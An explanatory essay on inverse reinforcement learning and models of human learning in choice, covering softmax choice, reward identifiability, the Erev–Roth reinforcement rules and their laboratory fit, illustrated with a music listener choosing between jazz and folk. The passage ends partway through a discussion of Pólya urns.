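# Inferring what people want when feedback shapes what they choose

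## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they choose. Suppose a listener on a music service can choose between jazz and folk, and plays jazz 80 per cent of the time. The listener may prefer jazz, perhaps by a wide margin, or may have found a good jazz album in the first week, kept returning to it, and never given folk much of a chance. Inferring the listener's preferences from the play counts therefore requires an assumption about how the listener chooses. Most work in IRL assumes that the listener already knows what each genre is worth to them and chooses accordingly, with some noise.

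A reward function assigns a number to each option or outcome to represent how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what it perceives, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make observed behaviour optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among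 them.

Inferring what people want from their choices is attractive largely for practical reasons. Nobody knows how to write down a reward function for scrambling an egg, but many people can scramble one while a machine records them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats this example from earlier work. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have long used a very similar approach, which they call dynamic discrete choice.

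### From play counts to a reward gap

People do not pick their favourite every time, so an observer needs a rule that connects rewards to probabilities. The usual rule is the softmax formula, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use as a common model for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. If R(c) is the reward of option c, the person picks c with probability

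P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer. A person who chooses in this way is a softmax chooser, or in much of the literature a "Boltzmann-rational" one. The number β sets how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost without fail.

For the listener, dividing the probability of jazz by the probability of folk makes the sum cancel:

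P(jazz) / P(folk) = exp(β [R(jazz) − R(folk)]).

An 80/20 split makes the left side 4. Taking logarithms gives R(jazz) − R(folk) = ln 4 / β, or about 1.39/β. With 100 plays, the standard error of the 1.39 is about 0.25, provided each play is an independent draw.

The noise has more than one possible explanation, and the explanations differ on how to interpret the 20 per cent of plays that went to folk. Rawat and Rust set out the derivation that economists favour. The listener always picks the option with the higher total value, but part of that value is a passing component, such as a mood, which the listener feels and the observer cannot see. If those components follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the softmax formula. Jeon and colleagues start instead from a chooser who settles for something close to the best, and show that softmax is the most random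 pattern of choice consistent with a given average shortfall. The folk plays were right for the listener at the time under the economists' explanation, but lapses under the other. An observer who has only the counts cannot tell which explanation is correct, but would need to know before trying to correct the listener's lapses.

### What the choices leave open

Even with unlimited data from a perfect softmax chooser, the observer cannot determine a unique reward function. Adding 5 to the reward of both genres leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. If β is unknown, the observer also cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product. A gap of 1.39 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.69 with β = 2 both produce the 80/20 split.

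A less obvious ambiguity appears once choices have consequences for later choices. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward function without changing which behaviour is optimal. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and whenever the person moves from s to s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount the person applies to rewards one step later. The name for this is potential shaping. It is harmless because the bonuses cancel along any path: what the person gains on arriving somewhere, the person pays back, with interest, by staying or leaving. Every plan that begins in the same situation ends up shifted by the same amount.

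Suppose γ = 0.9, and give the service's jazz page a potential of 10 and its home page a potential of 0. Opening the jazz page now earns a bonus of 9, each further step spent there costs 1, and going back to the home page costs 10. An observer who settled on this version would describe a person who loves opening the jazz page and mildly dislikes being on it. An observer who settled on the version without bonuses would describe nothing of the kind. Both would predict the same behaviour at every step. (Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all situations have the same potential.)

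Choices also stay the same when reward moves between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the action's average reward. If a shuffle button plays familiar and new tracks equally often, a listener who values familiar tracks at 2 and new ones at 0 gets an average of 1 from pressing it, and so does a listener with those values swapped. As long as the odds stay even, the two press the button equally often. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a softmax chooser with a known β, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when some combination of this kind of redistribution and potential shaping turns one into the other.

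Ng and Russell started from a harder case, in which the person always takes the best option. The observer then learns only that nothing else was better, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore proposed, as a heuristic, picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. The softmax observer doesn't need this heuristic, because how often the person picks the second-best option indicates how much worse it is than the best. However, that estimate is only as good as the assumed form of the noise.

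### Why observers assume fixed probabilities

Everything so far assumes that the listener's choice probabilities do not change. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person they observe is trying to maximise reward, is not exploring, and follows a stationary policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is stationary if those probabilities do not change with time or with anything the person did or saw earlier. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also restrict their estimation to stationary softmax policies. A static observer assumes that fixed rewards determine the person's choice probabilities and that experience does not change those probabilities.

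Fixed probabilities simplify the inference, because the probability of a whole record of choices is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Suppose an observer takes β = 1 and considers only two hypotheses, that jazz is worth one unit more than folk or one unit less. The observer starts with even odds. Each jazz play multiplies the odds in favour of "more" by e, about 2.7, and each folk play divides them by e. Eight jazz plays and two folk plays leave odds of e⁶, about 400 to 1. The observer needs only the counts, not a record of how much the listener enjoyed any track.

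A static observer also ignores the order of the plays. Two folk plays followed by eight jazz plays give 400 to 1, and so do eight jazz plays followed by two folk plays. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a listener who tried folk twice at the start and then abandoned it from one who has just begun to try it.

The assumption is reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same roads for ten years and has probably found out what they are like. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly allow for a person who learned in the past and has now settled. In one of their tests, they observed a simulated agent that had learned by trial and error and stopped somewhat short of the best policy. Their method still recovered its rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm did. But the assumption rules out a person who is still learning while the observer watches, such as a new subscriber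 to a music service. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) point out that people facing a new environment or task change what they do as they learn about it.

### Three meanings of "endogenous preference"

Preferences are endogenous when they depend on a person's own past choices and on the feedback to those choices. Feedback here means the payoff of a choice, in money or enjoyment, or news of that payoff. People may call preferences endogenous whenever choice probabilities change with experience, but the term covers at least three processes, which are easy to confuse because each can produce the same play counts.

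One way feedback can shape choices is through learning. How much the listener would enjoy folk is fixed, but the listener does not yet know it and learns more from each folk album. The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose payouts the player can discover only by playing. Rawat and Rust note that to describe such a person as an optimal chooser, a modeller has to include the person's current beliefs about the rewards and update them after each choice. Only the beliefs change, so the observer still has a fixed reward function to infer.

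Another is habit. The listener is more likely to play jazz today because they played it yesterday, even though they don't enjoy it any more than before and have learned nothing new. Economists call this kind of effect state dependence. In a broad sense, habit also includes repeating a choice because it was rewarded, as in the models of Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, where each payoff strengthens the choice that earned it. This kind of habit is hard to separate from learning, since the payoff is also evidence about the choice. Under habit, the reward function stays fixed, but choices can drift away from what it favors.

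The remaining process is a change of taste. After thirty hours of jazz, the listener notices more in it and enjoys it more. The true rewards in June then differ from those in January, and no single reward function fits the whole record of choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of treating the preferences behind human behaviour as static. They argue that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to serve them.

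Suppose the listener plays jazz in 70 per cent of the first fifty plays and 90 per cent of the next fifty. A static observer who pools all hundred plays gets 80 per cent and infers a gap of 1.39/β. The two halves imply gaps of 0.85/β and 2.20/β, so the pooled figure doesn't describe the listener in either half. If the listener was learning, the later figure is probably the better guide because it rests on more experience, although a listener who has stopped trying folk is no longer learning about it. If habit was building up, the rise doesn't reflect any change in enjoyment. If taste changed, both figures can be correct, each for its own period.

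### Four uses of an inferred reward

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the observer will use the inferred reward function for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) formalises this idea as the ambiguity tolerance of an application. The ambiguity does no damage if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that application, however much the functions differ otherwise. The analysis assumes that the observer has the right model of how the person chooses, but asking what an inference is good enough for is just as useful when the model is wrong.

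Predicting the next choice is the least demanding use. Someone who forecasts that the listener will play jazz tomorrow with probability 0.8 only needs that probability to persist, whether the cause is enjoyment or habit. The forecaster does not need a reward function either, since one can copy a pattern of behaviour without a theory of its purpose.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe preference elicitation as finding out whether a person prefers some events to others and, if so, by how much. An estimate can rank the options correctly even if it is badly wrong about how much more the person likes one than another. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who wrongly assumes a person chooses according to the softmax formula will still identify the best behaviour if the person takes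 every action sometimes and the best action most often. This condition is lenient, but it fails for the listener who got stuck on jazz after one lucky album, if they would in fact have enjoyed folk more.

To measure how much better one option is than another, an observer needs the unit as well as the sign of the difference. A service that wants to know whether the listener would miss jazz enough to pay for it has to convert 1.39/β into a meaningful unit. An observer who sets β at half its true value will double the estimated gap. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer using the softmax model can recover the full ranking of policies (every possible way of behaving, from best to worst) despite an error in β, but not despite any other error in the model. So an observer who needs more than the top of the ranking has very little room for mistakes about how the person chooses, and even the full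 ranking does not provide a unit.

The most ambitious use of inferred rewards is choosing for the person in a new situation. This is the main reason to infer rewards rather than copy behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function is the most transferable description of a task, since one can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

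These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. In the shuffle button example, suppose the listener's past choices imply that a podcast is worth 0.5 and the button is worth 1 on average. The service then changes the button so that it plays new tracks 90 per cent of the time. If the listener values familiar tracks at 2 and new ones at 0, pressing the button is now worth 0.2, so the podcast is the better choice. If those values are swapped, pressing it is worth 1.8, so the button is better. Both sets of values fit the old data perfectly, so an assistant choosing for the listener has to guess. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if the new environment responds to actions in any way differently from the old one, or if the discount differs at all, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly will recommend the wrong behaviour in the new one.

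The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible reward functions. A researcher will do better if they can observe the same person in several environments or justify assumptions that rule some functions out. The Danish economists had to rely on such assumptions. But both remedies assume that the reward function doesn't change. If the listener's taste grows with exposure, what the assistant plays next will help determine what the listener enjoys next year. Someone then has to decide whether to choose music for the listener's present tastes or their future ones, and no amount of data on past plays can settle that.

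## The Erev–Roth models of choice and how well they fit people

A softmax model with fixed rewards doesn't include learning. To describe a listener who is still finding out how much they enjoy jazz and folk, an observer needs a rule for how each payoff changes the next choice. In the 1990s, the economist Alvin Roth and the psychologist Ido Erev proposed one of the simplest such rules and compared it with people's choices in laboratory games. The rule predicts group averages surprisingly well but predicts an individual's next choice much less accurately. Psychologists now disagree about whether people keep a running tally of payoffs at all.

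### The basic rule

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, give each option a propensity, a positive number that stands for its accumulated strength. The propensities have some starting values before the person has any experience. The person then picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total:

p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σ q_j(t),

where q_k(t) is the propensity of option k in round t and the sum runs over all the options. If the person picks k and receives a payoff x, that payoff goes onto the propensity of k:

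q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x.

Every other propensity stays as it was, and the next round begins with the new shares.

Suppose the listener starts with a propensity of 5 for each genre. A jazz album gives them 4 points of enjoyment and a folk album gives them 6, but they don't know this yet. Three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Chance of jazz | Choice | Payoff | Jazz propensity afterwards | Folk propensity afterwards |
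|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/10 = 50% | jazz | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 9/14 = 64% | jazz | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 13/18 = 72% | folk | 6 | 13 | 11 |

In round four, the listener has a 13/24, or 54 per cent, chance of choosing jazz. Folk is the better genre for them, but jazz is still more likely because they happened to play it twice.

Roth and Erev wanted the rule to reproduce two regularities that psychologists had found in both people and animals. One is the law of effect, which dates back at least to Edward Thorndike in 1898: choices that have led to good outcomes become more likely. The other is that learning curves start steep and then flatten. Both follow from a line of algebra. If S is the sum of the propensities before the choice, a payoff of x from option k raises the probability of k by

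x(1 − p_k) / (S + x).

This is positive whenever x is positive and grows with x, which gives the law of effect. Every payoff also adds to S, so the same payoff has less influence as experience builds up. The listener's first jazz album raised the chance of choosing jazz by 14 percentage points. The second was just as enjoyable but raised it by only 8. If both propensities had already reached 250, another such album would raise it by only 0.4 points.

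A person doesn't need to form beliefs about other players or work out what an untried option would have earned to follow the rule. Roth and Erev chose such a rule deliberately, because the players in their experiments could not see each other's full strategies and the data did not show what anyone believed. Harley had already proposed the rule in 1981 as an approximation of evolutionary dynamics. *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser* (Bereby-Meyer and Erev, 1998) connects its proportional shares with Herrnstein's experiments on pigeons, whose choices between two options matched the ratio of the rewards they had accumulated from each.

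Proportional shares respond to payoffs differently from the softmax formula. Adding the same amount to every reward slows down a learner who follows the basic rule but makes no difference to a softmax chooser. With 100 extra points on every album, the listener would be comparing 104 with 106, and the propensities would mostly reflect how often they had played each genre. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the starting propensities, so its influence fades as experience accumulates, whereas its effect on a softmax chooser never fades.

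### Cutoff, experimentation and forgetting

The basic rule never drops an option completely, and it eventually almost stops responding to new payoffs. Roth and Erev tried three changes to the rule.

A cutoff sets to zero any probability that falls below a small threshold, 0.01 in Roth and Erev's simulations, and that option is never chosen again. The drawback, they point out, is that a person who happens to keep repeating a poor option, and gets a small positive payoff each time, can permanently lose the better options.

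The experimentation parameter, ε, is the fraction of each payoff that the model credits to the neighbours of the chosen option, on the assumption that success with one choice also encourages similar ones. If a bargainer successfully demands 7 units out of 10 and ε is 0.05, the propensity to demand 7 rises by 6.65, and the propensities to demand 6 and 8 rise by 0.175 each. Options close to a popular one therefore always keep some chance of being chosen.

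A forgetting parameter, φ, shrinks every propensity by a factor of 1 − φ at the end of each round. This leaves the shares unchanged but stops the total from growing without limit. With φ = 0.001 and an average payoff of 4, the total levels off at about 4,000, where forgetting removes as much each round as the payoff adds. From then on, new payoffs have roughly the same influence however long the person plays.

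None of these versions can handle losses, because a large enough loss would make a propensity negative. One remedy is to measure every payoff from the lowest possible one. In a game whose outcomes are −4 and 0, losing 4 then counts as 0 and losing nothing counts as 4. Bereby-Meyer and Erev credit this version to a 1996 paper by Erev and Roth, and ran it with the parameters that best fitted the data in Erev and Roth's 1998 study, including ε = 0.2 and φ = 0.1. As a side effect of the remedy, adding a constant to all payoffs no longer affects learning, because the lowest payoff shifts by the same amount.

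### Ten rounds of three games

Roth and Erev first compared the rule with experiments in which people played one of three games ten times against changing opponents. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 1,000 tokens, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for a single object, and the seller can accept or refuse the highest bid. In the best-shot game, two players in turn decide how much to contribute to a shared good, but only the larger contribution counts, so it is wasteful for both to contribute.

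Game theory makes very similar predictions for all three games. If everyone cares only about money and foresees how the others will respond, one side gets all or nearly all of the gains. A responder in the ultimatum game, for instance, should accept 5 tokens out of 1,000, because 5 is better than nothing.

The market game went much as predicted. By round ten, between almost 40 and over 70 per cent of bids were at the highest possible prices, depending on the country. In the best-shot game, the first movers who knew both players' payoffs all learned to contribute nothing and leave the cost to the other player. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the most common demand in the first round was 500 tokens in all four countries, and in the tenth it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia. It had risen to 600 in Israel, and in Japan 550 and 600 were the most common.

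To see whether the rule would produce the same pattern, Roth and Erev reduced each game to a manageable number of options, such as nine possible demands in the ultimatum game. They estimated starting propensities from the first two rounds of each experiment and let simulated players learn from there. The simulated players approached the predicted outcome in the market and best-shot games but stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. In the Israeli simulations, the most common demand typically rose from 50% of the total to 60% by about round four. In most of the Slovenian simulations, it was still 50% after a thousand rounds.

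This happens because the two sides of the ultimatum game learn at different speeds. A responder gains very little by accepting a very greedy demand, so doing so barely strengthens the tendency to accept. A proposer gets nothing when a greedy demand is rejected, but may get more than half the total with a moderately high demand. Proposers therefore learn to moderate their demands before responders learn to accept greedy ones. Once greedy demands are rare, responders have few chances to learn about them.

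This result was encouraging, but the test was not very strict. Because the starting propensities came from the same data, the rule had to explain only how behaviour changed, not why Israelis and Slovenians began differently. In the market simulations, Roth and Erev also let every buyer learn from the winning bid as well as from their own payoffs. Even so, the simulated buyers learned more slowly than real people, and after ten rounds only 8 to 38 per cent of their bids were at the top price.

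The versions with a cutoff, experimentation and forgetting hardly differ in their predictions about the ultimatum game until about the ten-thousandth round. Roth and Erev argue that the earlier period is the one that matters in practice. Roth had studied the history of several annual labour markets, and none had gone more than fifty years without a change large enough to make it a new game. If other settings are similar, an observer will often be watching people who are still learning.

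### Longer games, and games drawn at random

Ten rounds are still very few. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game in which players should, in theory, randomise in fixed proportions, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also ran a new experiment. Even a reinforcement rule with a single adjustable parameter predicted behaviour better than the equilibrium did. Erev and Roth also predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others, so the rule's success did not depend on fitting it to the behaviour it predicted. Adding forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions further, as did allowing players to be more rational.

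The choice of games remained a worry, because equilibrium had predicted play noticeably less well in the games some experimenters picked than in those others picked. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) therefore drew 40 two-player games at random. Each pair of participants played one game 500 times, earning 4 cents for each win. The researchers fitted several models to play in 30 of the games and used them to predict play in the other ten.

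To put the prediction errors on a meaningful scale, they asked how many pairs of players one would have to watch before the average of those pairs predicted the next pair as well as the model did. Let V be the variance among people in the same position in the same game. The average of m other people then predicts a new person with an expected squared error of V + V/m. If the model's mean squared error is M, the two methods are equally good when

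m = V / (M − V).

Erev and colleagues call this the equivalent number of observations. For reinforcement learning in the first 100 rounds, V is 0.03204 and M is 0.03290, so m is about 37.

| Model | Rounds 1–100 | Rounds 401–500 | All 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.4 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 9.8 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Normalised fictitious play | 7.1 | 107.1 | 13.6 |
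| Experience-weighted attraction | 7.0 | 15.4 | 8.7 |

In fictitious play, a person tracks what each option would have paid against the opponent's actual choices and leans towards the better one. The normalised version makes choices less decisive when payoffs vary more. The very large figures in the table are imprecise because M and V are almost equal in those cases, so a tiny change in either would change the result a lot. But over the 500 rounds as a whole, watching a single pair of players was more informative than the equilibrium prediction, and every learning model did far better than that prediction. Reinforcement learning was especially good in the early rounds, even though it ignores the odds and the opponents' choices, both of which the participants knew.

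By 2007, however, the reinforcement model defined a propensity as an average of past payoffs, weighted towards recent ones, instead of a running total. It also used the softmax formula to calculate choice probabilities, instead of making them proportional to the propensities. The results therefore support the general idea that people come to choose more often what has paid well, but not the exact formulas of the 1995 model.

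### What happens when every payoff shifts by the same amount

One way to test the arithmetic is to add a constant to all payoffs. Bereby-Meyer and Erev asked people to guess, 500 times in a row, which of two events would happen. One event happened 70 per cent of the time, so the best policy was to guess it every time and be right in 70 per cent of trials. Earlier studies had found that people tend to guess it only about 70 per cent of the time for the first 100 or 200 trials, which makes them right in 58 per cent, and then improve slowly.

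One group of participants earned 4 points for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. A second group gained 2 points or lost 2, and a third lost nothing or lost 4. In all three groups, guessing the more likely event was worth an average of 1.6 points more per trial than guessing the other. But the 0/4 group learned more slowly than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

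Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, found a smaller effect of the same kind in a two-player game. They then moved the payoffs further from zero in a new guessing experiment. Some participants earned 2 or 6 points per trial and others lost 6 or 2, with starting endowments that made up for the difference. The eight-point shift had no detectable effect, and both groups learned about as slowly as the people who had earned 0 or 4. The experiment had only 28 participants, so a small difference could have been missed, but there was no detectable difference in two further experiments either, which mixed in 50 trials that always paid zero.

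The simple versions of the rule do not fit these results well. If people measured payoffs from the lowest possible one, adding a constant to every payoff would never matter. Erev and Roth had also proposed a reference point that starts at zero and slowly moves towards the payoffs a person is used to. That version correctly predicts slower learning with 0/4, but it also predicts a large difference between 2/6 and −6/−2. It further implies that people who earn 100 or 104 points per trial would still choose almost at random after 500 trials, even if the same event happened every time.

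One repair assumes that people sometimes pick the option that has led to losses less often. With payoffs of −2/2 or −4/0, this tactic favours the likelier event. It gives no guidance with 0/4 or 2/6, where nobody ever loses, or with −6/−2, where everybody always loses. A model that includes this tactic fitted the guessing experiments best, with only two parameters. A second repair, in which the reference point and memory adjust faster when payoffs are far from the usual range, was better at predicting 12 earlier games. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth devised both repairs after seeing the results, and they do not claim to have found the right model.

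How quickly someone learns to prefer the better of two options therefore depends on which outcomes they experience as losses, as well as on the difference between the payoffs. In the guessing experiments the losses were explicit, but with music it is hard for an observer to tell what counts as a loss. A mediocre album might be a small gain to someone who would otherwise sit in silence and a loss to someone who gave up a favourite record to hear it.

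### Forgone payoffs and stated beliefs

In the basic rule, an option's propensity changes only when the person picks that option. But people often find out what they missed. A driver who took the motorway may hear that the back road was clear. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*, allow for this in a model that combines reinforcement with learning about forgone payoffs. Each option has an attraction A, and after round t

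A_k(t) = [(1 − φ) N(t − 1) A_k(t − 1) + w_k x_k(t)] / N(t).

Here x_k(t) is what option k paid or would have paid, and φ is again a forgetting parameter. The weight w_k is 1 for the option the person chose and δ for every other option. N(t) measures accumulated experience and follows N(t) = ηN(t − 1) + 1, where η controls how fast earlier experience fades. The attractions then go into the softmax formula.

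If δ is 0, only payoffs the person received count, and the model becomes a form of reinforcement learning. If δ and η are both 1 and there is no forgetting, each attraction is an average of the payoffs the option would have given so far, which is fictitious play. Values of δ between 0 and 1 describe someone who responds to missed payoffs, but less strongly than to received ones. For example, if the listener plays jazz and then learns that the folk album would have been worth 6, a model with δ = 0.5 credits folk with 3.

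Experience-weighted attraction is the natural choice when people can see what they gave up. Estimates of δ vary widely between settings, however. Bereby-Meyer and Erev report that Camerer and Ho estimated it at 0.79 for a game with six options per player, while Erev, Roth and colleagues got 0.3 from their 30 random games. The five-parameter model fitted the data from those 30 games more closely than any other model, but it predicted the ten new games slightly less well than the simpler reinforcement models. Its extra flexibility also helps little in cases like the music service, because a listener who plays jazz does not normally find out how much they would have enjoyed folk.

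Camerer and Ho still derive a person's expectations from past outcomes. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, asked people about their expectations directly. Participants played a simple two-player game 60 times. Before each round, they wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to make each choice, and they earned more money for accurate predictions. Nyarko and Schotter used each round's stated beliefs to predict that person's next move. A control group that did not report beliefs played no differently.

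Each model's score is the average squared gap between its prediction and the actual choice. Lower is better, and always predicting fifty-fifty scores 0.25. For people who faced the same opponent throughout, the model with stated beliefs scored 0.126, experience-weighted attraction scored 0.198 and the Erev–Roth rule scored 0.247, barely better than predicting fifty-fifty. When opponents changed every round, the scores were 0.121, 0.170 and 0.235. People in these games switched abruptly between choices, while the Erev–Roth rule's predictions formed an almost flat line through the middle of those choices.

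The comparison is somewhat lopsided because stated beliefs provide new information just before every choice, which observers of ordinary behaviour rarely have. But a difference in scoring helps explain why reinforcement learning did so well in the random games and so badly here. Erev, Roth and colleagues scored predictions of how often people chose each option over 100 rounds or more. Nyarko and Schotter scored predictions of individual choices, and a rule can predict the overall proportion correctly without predicting when a person will switch. Inverse reinforcement learning usually works from the probability of each single choice, so Nyarko and Schotter's test is more relevant to it.

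### Small samples and rare outcomes

Most of these models use a person's entire history of payoffs, even if they give older payoffs less weight. People may instead rely on a few outcomes that come to mind. The two approaches lead to very different behaviour when an important outcome is rare.

Suppose one option always pays 1 point, and another pays 15 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The risky option is worth 1.5 points on average. Someone who recalls five of its past outcomes at random will recall no wins 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and will then take the safe point. They will choose the better option only 41 per cent of the time, however many rounds they have played. Someone who averaged all the past outcomes would eventually see that the risky option pays more.

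Reliance on small samples is one explanation for the description–experience gap. People tend to give a one-in-ten outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but to choose as if it were rarer than it is when they learn the odds from experience. Part of the reason may be that most small samples do not contain the rare event. If one album in ten in a genre is wonderful, the genre will seem dull to most people who remember only five albums from it, though they might be eager to explore it if a critic told them the odds.

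The guessing experiments could not have revealed much of this, because their rarer event still happened 30 per cent of the time. Erev, Roth and colleagues cite a 2005 observation by Erev and Barron that differences between learning models become much clearer in tasks with limited feedback and important low-probability outcomes. The similar scores of the learning models in the random games may therefore be due as much to the games as to the people playing them.

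### Values, or memory and habit

All the learning rules so far keep a score for each option and adjust it based on payoffs. The usual version in psychology is the delta rule, which moves an option's value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest payoff. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, questions whether people do this at all. Collins reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants, from tasks that let researchers separate the processes that contribute to learning. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained the results best, and neither process resembles standard reinforcement learning.

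*RL Debates 5* (2025), Sensorimotor AI's summary of a talk by Collins, distinguishes working memory from a slow process. Working memory can hold only a little but takes into account whether an outcome was good or bad. The slow process links a situation with whatever the person did in it, regardless of the outcome.

A process that ignores outcomes can still help people learn from them, by strengthening good choices that another process made. Suppose habit adds one unit to an option every time the person picks it, whatever the payoff. If working memory steers the person to the better option in eight choices out of ten, habit will come to favour that option by about four to one. It then looks as if the person has learned that the option is worth more, but habit has only copied the choices that memory made. If memory had steered the person to the worse option, habit would have come to favour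 that one instead.

This kind of habit is narrower than the broad sense of the word, which includes the Erev–Roth models. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* makes the same distinction. A dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys becomes more likely to obey later, even after the treats stop. Ordinary reinforcement learning captures this well, but the value of the treats drives the whole process, whereas a habit in the strict sense does not depend on outcomes.

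Other recent work casts doubt on the single running score. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of conventional learning models with neural networks to find out which assumptions a large data set of human choices supported. The models that succeeded needed separate, flexible memory variables that could track the past in detail, rather than only a value that moves a little after each reward.

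*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reaches a related conclusion about a task in which people chose repeatedly among four keys and received between 1 and 100 points per choice. In the best account, the latest payoff completely replaced the chosen key's old value, while the values of the other keys drifted towards a recent average of all payoffs. The most recent reward therefore makes people more likely to repeat a choice, but earlier rewards make them more likely to switch, because those rewards have raised the values of the alternatives and no longer count towards the chosen key. In the basic Erev–Roth rule, by contrast, every past payoff from an option favours that option forever.

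Researchers still use reward learning as one component of their models. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* combines the delta rule and the softmax formula with a habit-like process that ignores outcomes. But the researchers expect the delta-rule component to reflect working memory as well, and they do not claim that it corresponds to a specific brain mechanism. A good fit from a reward-learning model is therefore weak evidence that people are computing values.

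Collins's conclusion applies to laboratory tasks in which people learn how to respond to what they see. Its implications for a listener who chooses albums over several months are less clear, because working memory doesn't last that long. Longer-term memories of particular albums might play the same role, but that would be a different model, which these experiments did not test.

### One history, several next choices

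Researchers are fairly sure that payoffs change later choices and that group averages usually shift faster at first than later. They are also fairly sure that people can take hundreds of trials to approach the best policy, even in a task as simple as guessing the more likely of two events. They don't yet know what a payoff changes in the person, and the answer makes a large difference even over three rounds.

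The listener played jazz twice, for 4 points each time, and then folk once, for 6. Under the basic rule, the chance of jazz in the next round is 54 per cent. If the listener instead compares average enjoyment so far (4 for jazz, 6 for folk) and chooses by the softmax formula with β = 1, the chance is 12 per cent. If choices depend only on habit, and each play adds 5 units to a genre's starting propensity of 5, the chance is 60 per cent.

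More choices would help an observer tell these listeners apart, but not always to learn what they enjoy. The extra enjoyment from folk affects what the listener does next under the first two rules, but not under pure habit, where the listener would have made the same choices if folk had been worth 1 point instead of 6.

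## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from an Erev–Roth chooser

Suppose the listener follows the basic Erev–Roth rule exactly, but a static observer assumes they are a softmax chooser with fixed rewards. After the listener plays one genre N₁ times and the other N₂ times, the observer estimates the difference between the two genres' rewards as ln(N₁/N₂)/β.

The β is part of the observer's model and corresponds to nothing in the listener, but it only changes the scale of the estimate. The more serious errors are in the logarithm, and most of them can be calculated exactly.

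### A gap between two equally good genres

Suppose a listener enjoys jazz and folk equally. Every album is worth 1 point, so the true gap in value between the genres is zero. Both propensities start at 1.

The rule is now identical to a game of chance called the Pólya urn. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that the urn began as a model of contagion. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of white balls eventually settles at a random value that differs from one run to the next.

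The distribution of that value is known. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) studies urns of this kind as a way to assign patients to treatments in a clinical trial. If both options always give a reward of m, and their propensities start at a and b, the long-run share of the first option follows a Beta(a/m, b/m) distribution. A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1. It is flat when both parameters equal 1, has a single peak between 0 and 1 when both are larger, and is concentrated near 0 and 1 when both are smaller.

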